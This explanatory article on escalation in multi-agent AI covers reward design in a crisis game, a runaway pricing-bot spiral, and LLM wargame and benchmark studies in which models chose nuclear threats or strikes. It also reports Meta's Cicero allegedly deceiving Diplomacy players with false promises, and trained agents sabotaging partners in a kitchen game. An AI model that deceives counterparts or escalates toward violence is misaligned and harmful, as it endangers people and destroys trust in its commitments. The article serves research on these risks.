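An agent that maximises its own score should escalate only if it expects the other state to hold back. If the other state escalates, the agent scores 1 by holding back and 0 by escalating. This incentive to hold back doesn't guarantee peace. In two of the game's equilibria, one state escalates and the other gives way. In a third, each state escalates half the time, so both escalate in a quarter of games.

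If a developer instead rewards each agent for its score minus the opponent's, the game becomes zero-sum. Escalating then raises an agent's reward by 3 points whatever the other agent does, so both escalate, and each scores 0 instead of 3. The developer might not notice, because the relative score is 0 in either case.

Damage that falls equally on both sides does not change a relative score. If mutual escalation left each state with -1,000 points instead of 0, the last two columns would stay the same. In a symmetric game like this one, escalating gives the better relative score whenever a lone escalator finishes ahead of its opponent, however bad a war would be.

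This can happen even when the reward is only partly zero-sum. Suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus w times the other state's score. If the other state escalates, the agent earns 0 by escalating and 1 − 4w by holding back. Once w exceeds 1/4, escalating is therefore better whatever the other state does. Holding back is better whatever the other state does only if w is below −1/2, meaning that the agent gains more than half a point for each point the other state scores.

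The example assumes that the states know the payoffs, move once and can't make binding promises. If the game is repeated, restraint is easier to sustain between states that maximize their own scores, because each can punish escalation by escalating in later rounds. The state being punished then scores at most 1 a round instead of 3. This threat doesn't deter a state that maximizes its relative score, because it can't score below 0 if it keeps escalating, and mutual restraint would also give it 0.

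### A $23 million book about flies

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and described them in a post included in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheapest. A few hours later, the other program set its price at 1.270589 times that new price.

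Each daily cycle therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, the price doubles about every three days, and a book that starts at $135 passes $23 million in about seven weeks.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and charged more because it would have to buy the first seller's to fill an order. Neither program learned anything or tried to harm the other. The prices rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1, and they would have fallen if it had been less than 1.

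A test of either program against a competitor with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a military system that responds with 10% more force than it receives would look moderate in isolation, but if two such systems faced each other, every exchange would raise the level of force by 21%.

A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, though it would also have prevented an occasional genuine sale above the limit. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second seller's then fell to $134.97.

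### Eight nations run by language models

Language models can also escalate without having been trained on crisis games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences after each turn.

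The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. The table shows the share of actions that were violent or nuclear in the neutral scenario, which began without an attack.

| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

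Rivera and colleagues scored each turn by the severity of the actions, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 during the neutral scenario, with sudden jumps in some runs. The other models' averages also rose, but most of the increases across the three scenarios were not statistically significant. All the models built up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed.

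This "neutral" scenario wasn't entirely neutral, because the prompts gave the nations histories and goals, and some wanted to change the world order while others wanted to preserve it. The researchers did little testing of nations without conflicting goals, so the results don't show that models create conflicts between such nations.

GPT-4-Base is the raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear actions made up 7% of its choices and none of GPT-4's, which suggests that this later training can restrain a model considerably. But a raw model also follows instructions poorly, so some of its attacks may have been closer to random choices than to signs of a preference for war.

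### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

A turn went like this:

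1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention, which didn't have to be true.
3. It chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the opponent's choice.
4. The simulation compared the two actions, and the side that had chosen the more forceful one gained territory in proportion to the gap.

A side won outright once its territorial lead reached 5 points. Payne also scored each action for severity, but the models couldn't see these scores. Limited nuclear use scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The table shows how often each model reached these levels.

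| Model | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above | Games at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When the side with less territory at the deadline would lose, it won six of eight games, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

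Threats rarely worked, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

### How much of this did the simulation cause?

Payne's scoring system was zero-sum, like the relative scores in the crisis game. The more forceful side gained territory from the other. A side that made a concession usually lost territory, because conceding widened the gap between the two sides' actions. Heavy fighting damaged both sides' forces, but the side with more territory still won.

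The rules also gave extra value to the first use of a nuclear weapon. Until one side acted at level 450 or above, the simulation scored a threat against cities as 350 instead of 850. If the opponent was fighting an all-out conventional war, which scored 100, the gap between the two sides was 250 before that point and 750 after it. Payne included this rule to represent the idea that such threats carry little weight until one side has crossed the nuclear threshold.

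The models couldn't see the numbers, though they could see how territory changed after each turn. The scenario descriptions encouraged escalation much more openly. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, whoever held more territory at the deadline would get the whole prize. A model that took these descriptions literally would escalate even if it had no general inclination to do so.

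The rules don't fully explain escalation, because models responded to them differently. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities.

Some of the headline figures also sound worse than the events behind them. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but Payne's university, King's College London, announced this as threats of nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. The paper's figure appears to include every action that scored at least 450. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, were threats, so actual use may have been less common.

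Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post about the study, points out that the simulation's accident rule caused two of these wars. The rule sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, to represent mistakes and technical failures. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions that scored 725 and 950, and the rule raised both to 1,000, the score for strategic nuclear war. Payne acknowledges this, but also describes GPT-5.2 as "willing to reach 1000", which is an overstatement. Still, GPT-5.2 showed little restraint, since even 725 is a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

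In another wargame, described in the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the two rounds where the players set their own agendas, the states avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. This suggests that the objectives a designer assigns may matter more than the weapons available, although two rounds are very little evidence.

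### Asking models for a single decision

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the opponent and the contest for territory. Eight models advised a real country in situations written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, they chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose nuclear threats or use in 8% to 23% of its answers, and nuclear use alone in less than 2%.

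That is far below the rates in Payne's games, but a model acts many times in each game. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, independently each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28% of games of average length. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which reached level 450 in 64% of Payne's games. The extra escalation could come from the territorial contest, the opponent's moves or the way Payne counted threats.

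The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

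Warning that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Payne's deadlines seemed to have a larger effect on GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. If the language a model reasons in can change its advice this much, a developer shouldn't treat a low rate in one test as a fixed property of the model.

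None of the models in these studies had trained by self-play on crises like the ones they faced. Payne uses "self-play" for games between two copies of a model, but the copies didn't learn from those games. So the studies don't show that self-play training causes escalation. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same crisis game, rewarding some for their own score and others for their score relative to their opponent's, then comparing how they handle a new crisis.

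The results are weak even as predictions of what current models would do in a real crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model acting as umpire can itself cause escalation, because the players respond to events as the model describes them. Rivera and colleagues' simulation used a model in a similar role. Matlin argues that wargames run by language models should not inform military plans or policy without an auditable case that they are safe to use. Such wargames could still serve as stress tests for AI advisers.

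Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control would prevent a model from launching a strike by itself, though it would make decisions somewhat slower. A model could still influence the decision through the options and assessments it gives to the people in charge.

### Changing the reward, and what it costs

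In the crisis game, an obvious remedy is to stop rewarding agents for the other side's losses. If each agent's reward is the two states' combined score, holding back is always better, and two such agents score 3 each. But these agents are easy to exploit. Against an agent trained on relative scores, a combined-score agent still holds back, so it gets 1 and its opponent gets 4.

Training each agent on its own score preserves its ability to stand firm, but it also preserves the equilibria in which one or both sides escalate. In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment were much harder to exploit than agents trained on the combined score, but they earned about a sixth less when they played each other.

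### Keeping self-play close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. A player usually needs allies to advance, but promises aren't binding. This makes Diplomacy a better test of crisis behaviour than chess, though it still rewards conquest.

Pure self-play works well in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games, and it was superhuman at that version. They also trained an agent this way for the seven-player game without negotiation. Its strategy was incompatible with the play of agents that had learned from human games, because the two kinds of agent had learned different conventions. More self-play wouldn't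 necessarily fix this, because nothing in self-play favours the human convention.

Bakhtin and colleagues' remedy was to give the agent a model of human play and penalise it for straying too far from that model. They described this method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). A network first learns to imitate human games, and self-play then applies the penalty with a strength of λ. As with AdvGame's ideal defender, the best policy chooses each move with probability proportional to

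(probability that a human would choose it) × exp(expected score / λ)

Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, again without negotiation. Both averaged higher scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

This is good evidence that an agent can stay close to human play and still be very strong. The tournament didn't measure escalation, so it isn't direct evidence about that. The reward still matters, as applying the formula to the crisis game shows. Suppose humans escalate 20% of the time, and the agent's reward is its relative score, so escalating is always worth 3 points more than not escalating.

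| Strength of the penalty, λ | How often the agent escalates |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 1 | 83% |
| No penalty | 100% |

The penalty reduces escalation, but the agent still escalates more often than the humans it learned from. An agent held very close to human play would also copy any human tendency to start wars.

An agent that stays close to human play is somewhat weaker, because it gives up moves that would score higher but that people rarely make. Training it also requires records of how people play. Diplomacy has a large archive of online games, but there have been few nuclear crises, and great powers have never used nuclear weapons against each other in one. An agent that does well against people can also still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, as KataGo did.

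### Was Cicero honest?

In 2022, Meta extended this approach to the full game, including negotiation, with an agent called Cicero. Cicero used the same kind of penalty to plan moves that fitted human play, and a language model to write messages that matched the plan. Rivera and colleagues point out that the core planning came from models trained by reinforcement learning, not from the language model alone. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

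Meta's researchers said they had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Its messages were meant to reflect the moves it was planning when it wrote them. But Cicero could change its plan before moving, so a message that was accurate when sent could be misleading by the end of the turn.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, disputed the description of Cicero as honest. In one example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this promise. By their account, Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England, so a late change of plan doesn't explain its behavior well.

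However, deception may not have been the main reason Cicero won. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at both deception and persuasion, and its strength came mostly from its choice of moves. These findings are compatible with Park and colleagues' examples, since an agent can deceive people without being good at it.

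The dispute matters for preventing escalation because a promise to hold back is useful only if the other side can rely on it. An agent whose messages match its current plans can still break a promise when its plans change. To be reliable, it would have to keep its promises even after a better move appeared, which would limit its options for winning.

### Finding weaknesses without rewarding sabotage

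Developers may still want to train an agent against an attacker when both sides can gain from cooperation. But the attacker can sabotage the game for both of them, as in the coin-collecting game described earlier. The rational policy gradient method, from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, prevents this by requiring the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

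For example, suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each chooses a side. Each scores 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. An ordinary attacker could block the corridor so that both score −1 whatever the other robot does, which would teach the other robot nothing. The new method rules out blocking because it is never a best response to any partner. The attacker can still choose the side that its partner handles badly, and the partner can learn from that.

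To enforce the requirement, the method gives the attacker a training partner called a manipulator:

1. The attacker trains only to maximise its own reward when playing with the manipulator.
2. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will change what the attacker learns, as LOLA does with its opponents.
3. It adjusts its behaviour so that the attacker learns a policy that exposes the victim's weaknesses.
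4. The victim trains against the attacker, and the developer discards the manipulator at the end.

The researchers tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that the method found. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and this partner moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is sensible with a partner that does the same, so the low score reflected a real weakness in the agent, not sabotage by its partner.

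Two earlier methods train agents to score well with their own partners and badly with others. In the same kitchen, these agents sabotaged unfamiliar partners by standing in front of the plates so that the partners couldn't finish a dish. This is a small example of training that creates hostile behaviour in a game with no reason for conflict. Agents trained with the new version of one of these methods scored 240 even with unfamiliar partners.

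The next table shows how much the protection lowered performance in a simplified game where partners score by collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other. It compares self-play with two versions of the new method. In one version, the attacker minimises the victim's score. In the other, it looks for situations where the victim does badly but another agent does well, a gap the researchers call regret.

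| Training method | Score in training | Score against a score-minimising attacker | Score against a regret-maximising attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| New method, minimising score | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| New method, maximising regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The regret version lost only 0.05 in training score and scored more than five times as much as self-play against the attacker that hurt self-play most. The score-minimising version lost about a third of its training score and was less robust in its worst case. Both did somewhat worse than self-play against the score-minimising attacker. The method also takes more computation than ordinary training, because the manipulator must calculate how its behaviour affects another agent's learning.

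The method deliberately leaves saboteurs out of training, so it doesn't protect against an opponent that will accept losses to cause harm. It also wouldn't rule out escalation in the crisis game. Escalating is a best response to a state that holds back, so an attacker could escalate and still meet the requirement.
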